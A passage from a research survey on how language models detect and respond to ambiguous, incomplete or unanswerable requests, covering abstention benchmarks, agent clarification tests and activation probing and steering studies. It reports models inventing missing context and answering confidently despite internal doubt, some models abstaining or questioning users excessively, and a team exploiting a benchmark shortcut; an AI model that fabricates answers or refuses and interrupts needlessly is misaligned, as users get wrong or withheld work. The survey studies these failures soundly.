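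The researchers built four groups of such problems. For the arithmetic groups, annotators translated school problems into equations, and the researchers discarded any problem that an annotator found ambiguous or solved differently from the original. They then removed one needed value and any irrelevant facts from each remaining problem. The model receives the incomplete problem and picks a question from a list that includes "No questions needed". The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

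| Problem type | Missing fact | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, as equations | The value of one variable | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Arithmetic, in words | One quantity | 91.3 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 86.8 |
| Logic | Whether an imaginary person has a certain trait | 49.9 | 37.4 | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| Planning | One fact about how some blocks are stacked | 42.3 | 47.3 | 7.5 | 24.5 |

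These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Problem size probably explains much of the difference between the groups, since the arithmetic problems average 3.5 variables, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. But a simple search program limited to ten steps still found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

A model might pick the wrong question because it could not have solved the problem even with the missing fact. To test this, Li and colleagues restored the fact and rescored only the items that the model could then solve. Gemini's accuracy on logic stayed at 37.4%, which they take to suggest that solving a problem and finding its gap are partly separate skills. But the logic filter removed almost nothing, because the answers are true or false and an item stayed in if the model solved any one of its completed versions. Even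 Gemma 2 2B, a small model that chose the right question 0.1% of the time, passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 items. The planning filter was much stricter and gives better evidence. Gemini solved completed versions of 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems, and on those it picked the right question 53.8% of the time.

Offering a list of questions also hints to the model that it may need one of them. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to give the answer or reply "not sure". Of the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to only 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Gemini, which had picked the right question for nearly all the equations, scored an F1 of 22.4 at identifying the incomplete ones, below the 42.9 expected from labelling the same proportion at random.

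### Reasoning models and their predecessors

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts. The datasets, which include BBQ, cover questions with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, events too recent for the training data, missing context and unclear intent. The team also made incomplete versions of three sets of mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, and kept the complete versions for comparison. This method would reduce Janet's problem to "How many eggs does she have now?", which leaves a far more obvious gap than removing one number.

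The main measure is recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have. It ranged from near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions, to near 100% on a set of questions that nobody can answer. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than the smallest.

In the most cited result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they reply. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each pair shares its size and original training data, so the extra training is the main difference. The drop appeared even in mathematics, where s1.1 answered complete problems more accurately than its predecessor. The reasoning models often invented the missing context. They expressed doubt more often in their working than in their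 final replies, but gave a definite answer anyway.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on complete problems, but its recall did not improve on one mathematics set and fell on another. Results from Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage of training, suggest a possible cause. Its recall rose on most kinds of question as it was trained on example replies and human preferences, then fell after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward gives no credit for saying that a problem has no answer.

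The comparison covered only two pairs of models, and the results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were mixed. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with human labels on only 88% of a sample. Telling the models when to abstain also raised recall in both kinds of model with little loss of precision, so they could abstain more than they did by default.

In 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models, on 500 test items each from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The study is mainly about a training method that rewards shorter reasoning, but its first experiment supports the 2025 result. The ordinary models did better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning models did the reverse. The gap between the two scores would also widen if reasoning training only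 improved answering, but the researchers report that the reasoning versions tended to abstain less reliably.

All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people. The human results come from 83 participants and 24 questions, and the participants had an easier task. They saw an example of each type first, then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem in a free reply, though their prompt warned that information might be missing.

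The 2026 models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest commercial models. Other results for those models do not follow the pattern. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 abstain far too often on Gu and Chen's logic questions, and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design in Yang and Wang's test without a false alarm. The loss of abstention therefore seems to result from how developers trained particular models, and may not be a general effect of long reasoning.

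### Removing details from agents' tasks

An agent can sometimes look for a detail that a request leaves out. If the request doesn't name the input file, for example, the agent can list the folder's contents. So whether a missing detail matters depends on the agent's environment as well as the request's wording. Pu and colleagues determine whether it matters by running agents and recording what happens.

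Their method, LHAW, starts with tasks from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas tests agents' use of many different tools. The first step is to find removable pieces of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash marks each piece and assigns it to one of four types:

| Type | What becomes unclear | Example of a vague request |
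|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary." |
| Constraint | Which limits or methods apply | "List top customers." |
| Input | Where to find the data | "Use the latest dataset." |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team." |

The model also gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability estimates how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is

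criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent could not find it anywhere in its environment. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

In the second step, the model rewrites the task without the chosen piece. For example, one task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives a colour code. The pipeline can delete the colour, blur it to "a specific shade of blue", or replace it with "an appropriate color". On 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash did worst after blurring, succeeding 19.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% after generic replacements and 29.6% after deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that models tend to make confident wrong assumptions about a phrase like "the file", but notice more easily when the information is missing entirely. The released benchmark nevertheless uses only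 deletions, of one or two pieces per task.

### Labelling a gap by what agents do

In the third step, agents attempt each altered task several times, and c is the number of successful runs. At the end of each run, the benchmark's checkpoints record which parts of the task the agent got right. This pattern of passes and failures is the run's end state, and |S| is the number of different end states across the runs.

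Suppose the original task is to save a list of users aged 18 to 34 as "users.csv". Checkpoint A tests whether the list is right, and checkpoint B tests the file name. The table shows how the rule would classify some possible results from three runs after a deletion.

| Run 1 passes | Run 2 passes | Run 3 passes | c | \|S\| | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A and B | 3 | 1 | Benign |
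| A and B | A | A and B | 2 | 2 | Divergent |
| A | A | Neither | 0 | 2 | Outcome-critical |
| B | B | B | 0 | 1 | New task, if a judge agrees |

In the last row, the deleted detail might be the age range. Every run then saves a list of all users, which fails the original checkpoint but fulfills the shortened request exactly. That request is complete, so it is unsuitable for testing whether agents ask about missing details. Under the published definitions, a variant with no successes and a single end state counts as both outcome-critical and a new task. Gemini 3 Flash chooses between the two labels by checking the shortened request and the agents' final replies to judge whether all the runs reached the same conclusion and completed the request as written.

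Of the 233 deletions in TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. Pu and colleagues dropped the new tasks and chose 285 variants across the three benchmarks, including some from each remaining class.

### Results on MCP-Atlas

Each agent attempted every variant three times without help, and three times with a tool for questioning a simulated user. Another model played the user. It was given the original task, but answered only questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. A variant counts as passed if at least one of the three runs in a set succeeded. The table gives percentages for the 100 MCP-Atlas variants.

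| Model | Original task | Detail missing | Detail missing, user available | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Opus 4.5 lost 53 points and recovered 31 of them by asking questions. GPT-5.2 recovered 32 points and asked questions in almost every trial. The developers of all five models have since released newer ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the percentages.

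Three models scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models had already passed. Some of the later failures could therefore be due to chance on a second attempt. But Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which weren't used to select the tasks, lost 48 and 49 points, so chance can't explain most of the fall.

The averages also depend on the mix of classes, which the researchers set at 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants. Results for each class are more informative:

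| Class | Opus 4.5, no user | Opus 4.5, with user | GPT-5.2, no user | GPT-5.2, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 14 | 70 | 14 | 76 |
| Divergent | 73 | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| Benign | 90 | 100 | 95 | 85 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the outcome-critical variants. The differences on benign variants amount to two tasks out of 20, too few to show that questions helped one model and harmed the other.

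The type of missing detail also mattered. Without a user to answer questions, Opus 4.5 passed 37% of the variants missing a constraint and 41% of those missing an input. The user's answers raised both rates by more than 40 points. It passed 92% of the variants missing context, but there were only about a dozen of these. Many variants lack two details of different types, so the categories overlap.

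Agents benefited less from the user on the other benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, no model gained more than about seven points. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials but gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Gain per question and busy users

A person who hands over a long task does not want constant interruptions. Pu and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the number of questions:

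gain per question = (score with user − score without) / questions asked

Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas by asking 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points but only 0.07 per question, which implies that it asked more than 400. A judge model also flagged excessive questioning in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any questions, a higher rate than for any other model.

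A high score does not always mean that an agent asked enough questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in the study, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, but it asked questions in only 18% of trials and improved by less than five points. The measure also counts questions from all three runs, although one successful run is enough for a pass. So an agent that asks the same necessary question in every run looks less efficient than one that asks it once and fails the other two runs.

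The researchers added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's prompt to test whether agents respond to the burden of an interruption. Improvement in the table is the increase in the average share of checkpoints passed, compared with 39.3% without a user.

| Note about the user | Questions | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
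| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The busy user received a third fewer questions than the user with no note, and the score was 6.6 points lower. The average gain was about 0.13 points per question in both cases, but the value of extra questions fell steeply. If we treat the rows as successive steps, the first 124 questions added 0.13 points each, the next 62 added 0.11, and the 80 after that added 0.03.

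Sonnet 4.5 also used its questions fairly sensibly. It asked 0.99 questions per trial when the detail was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was benign and the user was busy. But the experiment can't show that the agent considered the user's time on its own initiative, because the "busy" note also included instructions on when to interrupt and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

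### Whose runs decide the label

Labelling by outcome avoids disputes over wording, but the labels depend on which agents the researchers run, because one agent may need a detail that another can do without. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking, while Sonnet 4.5 passed 45%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%.

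GPT-5.2 also passed all 69 divergent and benign variants. If its own runs had supplied the labels, the rule would produce exactly this result, zero on one class and 100% on the other two. Its overall score of 69% would then reflect only the chosen mix of variants. Its rise to 91% with a user, the largest on that benchmark, would also be partly suspect, since on a second attempt it might have passed some of the 31 variants it had failed without asking the user anything.

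An agent can also succeed by luck when a detail it needs is missing. Suppose the deleted detail is a choice between two equally likely file formats, and the agent picks one at random in each run. All three runs will fail 12.5% of the time, which would make the variant count as outcome-critical. The variant is just as likely to count as benign, and has a 75% chance of counting as divergent. If the agent instead always picks the format used in the original task, the variant will count as benign every time, even though a user who wanted the other format would receive the wrong file. More runs would make a benign result less likely for the agent that picks at random, but not for the agent that always picks the same format.

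Running several different agents would help with both problems. A detail is more likely to be necessary if agents from several developers all fail without it. Another remedy is to vary the deleted value. If two requests differ only in that one asks for a spreadsheet and the other for a text file, deleting the format makes them identical, and an agent that always chooses the same format can satisfy at most one of them.

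### Conversations without a clear twin

Several teams tested clarification in conversation at SemEval-2026, an annual competition for language-processing systems. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' benchmark, in which a model answers the last question of a conversation from supplied passages. Some of these questions are underspecified. For example, one asks when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, but the passages cover five different seasons. A good reply lists the options if there are few, and always ends by asking the user for more information.

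*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models in the team's winning system scored on each type of question. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine two measures of agreement with a reference reply and one measure of faithfulness to the passages.

| Model | Answerable (285 questions) | Partly answerable (47) | Underspecified (78) |
|---|---|---|---|
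| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Every model did much worse on underspecified questions. Qwen3-235B did best on them, probably because it asked for clarification more readily. The team's full system, which picked the most faithful of several candidate replies, scored slightly below GLM-4.6 alone on these questions. A reply can be faithful to the passages and still answer a question the user did not mean to ask.

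The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a short, sensible clarifying question might score poorly on these measures when the reference reply is longer. The competition left underspecified questions off its leaderboard, and Rosenthal and colleagues evaluate them with a separate judge that checks whether a reply asks for the missing information. They also report consistently low results by this method, even though their prompt told models to say when they needed clarification.

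The underspecified questions also have no matching versions that are clearly specified. Annotators either wrote a conversation that ended in an underspecified question or added such a question to the end of an existing conversation. The organisers then added passages chosen to support several interpretations. Underspecified and answerable questions therefore differ in topic, passages and how well they fit the conversation, and any of these differences could affect the scores.

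Unpaired questions can also contain shortcuts, and this benchmark had a large one. According to *MTRAGEval*, IBM's web page for the competition, teams would not receive the label for whether a question was answerable. But all 97 unanswerable questions came without passages. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed this, had their system reply "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, and got a perfect score on those questions. They recommend supplying irrelevant passages instead.

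Many of the underspecified questions would be easy to pair with fully specified versions. Adding a season number to the *Grey's Anatomy* question would give it a single answer while keeping the conversation and passages the same. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions would then measure the effect of the missing number.

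## What models represent internally but do not say

The models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked about an ambiguity, even when they could recognise it if prompted. Researchers have looked for such unreported information by comparing a model's activations on matched clear and flawed inputs. Activations are the numbers, usually several thousand, that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or part of a word). If the activations for "She had missed the ferry" differ in a regular way from those for "Elena had missed the ferry", they contain some information about the ambiguity, regardless of the model's reply.

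### Probes, directions and matched pairs

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, and that the clear and ambiguous versions of two passages produced these:

| Passage | Clear version | Ambiguous version |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Concert | (5, 1) | (7, 2) |

A difference-of-means direction is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other. Here the averages are (5, 2) for the ambiguous versions and (3, 1) for the clear ones, so the direction is (2, 1). An activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The clear ferry passage scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the ambiguous one scores 8. The clear concert passage scores 11 and the ambiguous one scores 16. The ambiguous version scores 5 points higher in both pairs, but a cut-off of 9.5, halfway between the group averages, misclassifies two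 of the four passages.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It learns a list of weights w and a constant b, then estimates the probability that a passage with activation h is ambiguous as σ(w·h + b), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With weights (0, 1) and a constant of −1.5, the probe classifies all four passages correctly. Because the first weight is 0, it ignores the first number in each activation, which mostly depends on the passage's subject.

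Matched pairs keep the topic from distorting the result. If a researcher compared only the clear ferry passage with the ambiguous concert passage, the difference would be (6, 1), of which (4, 0) would come from the change of topic. A probe trained on many such examples could score well by detecting concerts instead of ambiguity. Differences in length or style between the two groups can cause the same problem.

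Researchers can also change activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Adding (2, 1) to the clear ferry activation gives (3, 2), the activation for the ambiguous version. Adding the probe's weights, (0, 1), instead gives (1, 2). The probe would classify this as ambiguous, but neither version of the passage produces it, so the later layers may not treat it as ambiguous.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this difference in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones was only 21% to 64% as effective as the difference of means at making the models favour true answers, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For positive and negative sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much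 its direction affects what a model writes.

### What a probe may be reading instead

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, compared probes with direct questions. They started with 40 ambiguous items of three types. Some have an ambiguous structure, such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", and some contain an ambiguous word, such as "Give me the bat!" The rest are pairs of phrases that sound alike, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach".

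Four kinds of edit expanded these to 1,529 items. Changing the word order or substituting a synonym, such as "binoculars" for "telescope", usually preserves the ambiguity. Substituting a random word ("book") or a rhyming one ("gyroscope") is meant to remove it, because people don't use these objects to see. The table shows how often four models of about 7 billion parameters correctly judged whether an item was ambiguous, averaged over eight prompts.

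| Model | Structure | Word meaning | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 36.0% | 40.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3 | 46.2% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

Gemma did best on structure only because it answered "yes" almost every time and about half of those sentences were ambiguous.

The researchers then trained probes on activations from Llama-3 and Gemma. The probes were at least 90% accurate at the last noun and the final punctuation mark, but only 60% to 70% accurate at the first noun and the verb.

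These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they appear. All 142 sentences in this experiment were variants of the telescope sentence, and in many of them the last noun alone determines the label. A probe could do well by learning which nouns name optical instruments. The probe had also trained on labelled variants of the same sentence, whereas the prompted models had seen no examples. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not alter the activations, so the experiment cannot show whether the models used this information.

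In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) looked for such shortcuts in SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Probes on five models scored an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance), but a classifier given only the questions' words scored 0.87, so most of the apparent signal was available from vocabulary.

Minimal edits remove this shortcut. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used a set of mathematics problems in which each unanswerable problem is a slightly edited answerable one. The word-based classifier scored 0.24 on these problems, probably because its training data could contain a nearly identical version of a test problem with the opposite label. It scored 0.48 on paired questions about passages. Probes did far better on both sets, so they must have picked up more than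 vocabulary.

Probes for conflicting instructions need a similar check. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would obey the system message or the user. Three types of probe scored between 81% and 97%. A classifier given only the type of constraint, the two styles requested and the direction of the conflict scored 80%, so the weakest probe was barely better than this baseline.

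### The shape of a question's activations

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, look for a signal in how the activations are arranged rather than along one direction. They treat the activations of a question's tokens at one layer as a cloud of points and link any two points closer than a distance ε. As ε grows, the points merge into groups until one group remains, and the links sometimes form loops that later fill in. A simple classifier judges the question using seven numbers that summarise the distances at which these events happen.

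On AmbigQA, this method had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 78.6% across eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A probe on seven selected neurons averaged 75.5%, and the best method of asking the models averaged 54.1%. The seven neurons were chosen using a method from *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which found that a handful of neurons, sometimes only one, could carry most of the information a full probe uses.

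The new method scored between 78.0% and 79.3% on eight quite different models. Scores this similar could mean that the method measures a property of the text, such as its length, rather than how each model processes it. A question with T tokens has T − 1 merges, and one of the seven numbers is the share of the total merging distance that comes from the five largest merges. If all merges happened at the same distance, this share would be 5/9, or 56%, for a question of ten tokens and 5/19, or 26%, for one of twenty. Clarified questions tend to be longer because they add details, so a classifier that uses only length would be a useful comparison.

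### Correct answers and answerable questions

A model can fail by answering an answerable question wrongly or by answering one that has no answer. Wagner tested whether the same signal detects both failures in models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each SelfAware question, Wagner recorded the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the words in its answer, and a probe's score for whether the question was answerable. The table shows the averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale.

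| Type of question | Confidence in answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest, but it is nearly the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The probe's score picks out unanswerable questions but hardly differs between correct and wrong answers. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

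The training labels could have caused the second result, since they grouped right and wrong answers together. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions. The probe still scored wrongly answered questions much more like correctly answered ones than like unanswerable ones, so the labels don't explain the pattern.

Because the words in SelfAware's questions reveal so much about their labels, Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59, and the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Confidence in the answer was nearly useless, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored between 0.43 and 0.67. The activations seem to contain information about false premises that the models' replies do not reveal, but much less than the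 near-perfect SelfAware scores suggest.

### Carrying a direction to new data

A probe that works only on the dataset it was trained on has probably learned something specific to that dataset. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested for this in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using four datasets of questions about passages. They computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer for several token positions. They then added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable".

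On the dataset it came from, the chosen direction detected slightly fewer unanswerable questions than a trained probe (83.6% vs. 87.0% for Llama and 81.9% vs. 86.4% for Gemma). On the other datasets, the probe's detection rate fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. However, the probe did better on MuSiQue, where a question requires facts from several passages.

Choosing a new cut-off for each dataset improved the direction's results further, although this requires labelled examples from that dataset. With new cut-offs, directions learned from passages reached F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE, so a signal for missing information evidently does not detect false premises well.

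Lavi and colleagues also examined 100 of the direction's errors by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions.

| Cause of error | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The passage contained the answer, but not clearly in the context of the question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Faulty or unclear grammar | 2 | 4 | 6 |
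| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The wrong labels were most common among the supposedly unanswerable items from Natural Questions. The dataset's builders had made these items by replacing the original passage with a similar one from the same article, which could also contain the answer. If the direction misclassifies about 16% of items and a quarter of those errors are due to wrong labels, correcting the labels would raise its accuracy by only about four points. Because the sample contains only errors, it excludes items where the direction matched a wrong label.

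Kamiński and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between datasets in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of the two sets of mathematics problems also worked on the other (AUC 0.77 to 0.97), as did probes trained on one of two sets of questions about passages (0.77 to 0.90). When probes were tested on a different kind of missing information from the one they were trained on, results varied with the model and the layer. Probes trained on SelfAware performed near chance on the minimally edited mathematics problems.

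Probes trained on single questions failed to transfer to conversations. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn, and tested whether the probes could detect when the model had enough information. In the middle and later layers, where they had worked best on single questions, the probes mostly performed at or below chance. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they classified the request as complete one or two turns too early. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier based on the words in the user's messages.

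### Changing the signal

Interventions test whether a direction affects what the model does. Lavi and colleagues added and subtracted their direction at strengths of up to 2. When they added it at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it at full strength, the models abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

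The direction clearly controls whether the model abstains, but these results do not show that it represents the absence of an answer in the passage. A direction that only made the model write "unanswerable" would have the same effect, and the researchers chose this one because it made that word more likely. If the direction made the model believe that the passage lacked the answer, we would also expect its explanations or its answers to related questions to change.

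*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* made the inputs more tightly matched. An AI model created pairs from shared templates, for three reasons to abstain:

| Reason to abstain | Version to answer | Version to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Limits of knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) |
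| Safety | Explain how to draft a weekly meal plan. | Explain how to pick a lock on a front door. |

The ambiguity pairs are the most closely matched. The safety pairs share a sentence pattern but differ in topic, so the direction computed from them may partly reflect the difference between locks and meals.

The researchers computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. In Qwen3-4B, adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more on ambiguous and unknowable questions, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The model already declined every harmful request. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. Before steering, the model gave a confident wrong answer when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. After steering, it reasoned that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. That reply is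 better evidence than a generic refusal because it addresses the ambiguity itself, but it is only one example. Adding the directions also made the model decline clear questions more often.

Directions from matched pairs had a larger effect than those from separately collected questions. This supports using matched pairs, but the test items came from the same templates, which gave the matched directions an advantage. The study did not test the directions on new types of data. The other model it used, Llama-3.2-3B, is also small.

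The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19 at the most effective layers (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Even so, subtracting the safety direction changed Qwen3-4B's answer about a role from not recognising it to naming a made-up actress. A developer who tries to reduce needless refusals this way could therefore increase fabricated answers.

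Ambiguity was also much harder to detect in the activations than the other two reasons. The separation between the two versions, relative to the spread within each, peaked at 2.65 for safety and 1.15 for knowledge, but never rose noticeably for ambiguity. However, Zhang and colleagues reported probe accuracies of 91% to 95% on AmbigQA, the source of these ambiguity pairs. The models and measures differ, but some of the clearer signal Zhang and colleagues found may come from differences in wording that closer matching removes.

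Jiang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with a separate direction for each question. To compute it, they found past questions whose activations had a similar shape, then subtracted the average activation for questions the model had answered directly from the average for questions where it had acknowledged a problem. Averaged over two datasets and both models, 51.15% of the steered replies acknowledged the problem, compared with 27.43% for a rival steering method that changed only seven neurons. The new method changed whole activations, so matching questions by shape may explain little of the improvement. The test included only flawed questions that the models had originally answered badly, so it could not show whether steering also makes models wrongly abstain on sound questions.

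### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models can detect unanswerable questions internally but answer them anyway. The title describes this detection as knowledge, but a successful probe is not enough to establish that. A model computes its activations from the text, so they may contain much information about the text that doesn't affect the reply. The probe is also trained on labels, and may combine pieces of information that the model never combines.

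If the model has usable knowledge of false premises, an instruction to use it should help. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions in CREPE questions. It objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe scored as most likely to contain a false premise, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. On equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of objections aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. Wagner describes precision as roughly tripling, which these rates do not support. The activations contained information that the model did not use well even when told to, so it would be misleading to say that the model knows the premise is false.

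Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiment supports the same conclusion. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions and sampled five answers to each. They called a wrong answer "confident" if the model gave it in at least four of the five samples, and "uncertain" if it gave it in at most two. They then pushed the activations towards "unknown". The table shows the change in how often the models abstained, in percentage points.

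| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Steering along this direction was far more effective than steering along a random one, and it made few correct answers wrong. But it mainly affected answers that already varied from sample to sample. If the models had internally represented their confident errors as wrong, one might expect steering to expose more of them. A different direction might do so.

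Matched pairs allow a more specific intervention than shifting every input in the same direction. A researcher could run the model on the clear ferry passage but replace the passage's score along the ambiguity direction with the score from its ambiguous twin. If the direction represents this ambiguity, the model should ask whether Maria or Elena missed the ferry. If the model only says that it can't answer, the direction probably controls refusal. The reverse swap should make the model answer the ambiguous passage without asking. As a control, swapping scores between two clear passages should change nothing.

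### Larger models

The evidence about interventions comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues' classification test included one with 70 billion parameters, but they steered only two of the smallest models. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models, so only the developers could repeat these experiments on them.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones because the internal signals can change with size. In Wagner's study, probes predicted whether an answer would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger ones. Wagner does not assume that the gap between activations and replies persists in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

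Larger models might also be better at reporting what their activations contain. Jiang and colleagues asked models to sort questions into nine categories, eight of them types of flaw. For Gemma-4-31B, the best prompt scored 45.3%, while a classifier that used the model's activations scored 37.4%. On AmbigQA, however, prompting the same model scored 56.3% and the classifier scored 78.9%. This difference could reflect the tasks more than the model, because a prompt can explain the definitions needed to sort flaws into named categories.

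## Using diagnostic results to improve models

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 contrast sets, each with a clear, a contradictory and an ambiguous version, and gets this invented profile:

| Version | Correct responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clear | 95 |
| Contradictory | 88 |
| Ambiguous | 30 |

The overall score of 71% would not reveal that most of the errors come from ambiguous inputs. But even the full profile doesn't tell the developer what to change. For that, someone has to read the 70 failed replies to ambiguous inputs, along with the model's reasoning, and sort them. Continuing the invented example:

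| Failure | What the model does with "She had missed the ferry" | Count | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Takes "she" to be Maria and never considers Elena | 20 | Add training examples with two readings |
| Misnaming the flaw | Says that the passage contradicts itself | 10 | Define the categories better, or train on pairs that differ only in category |
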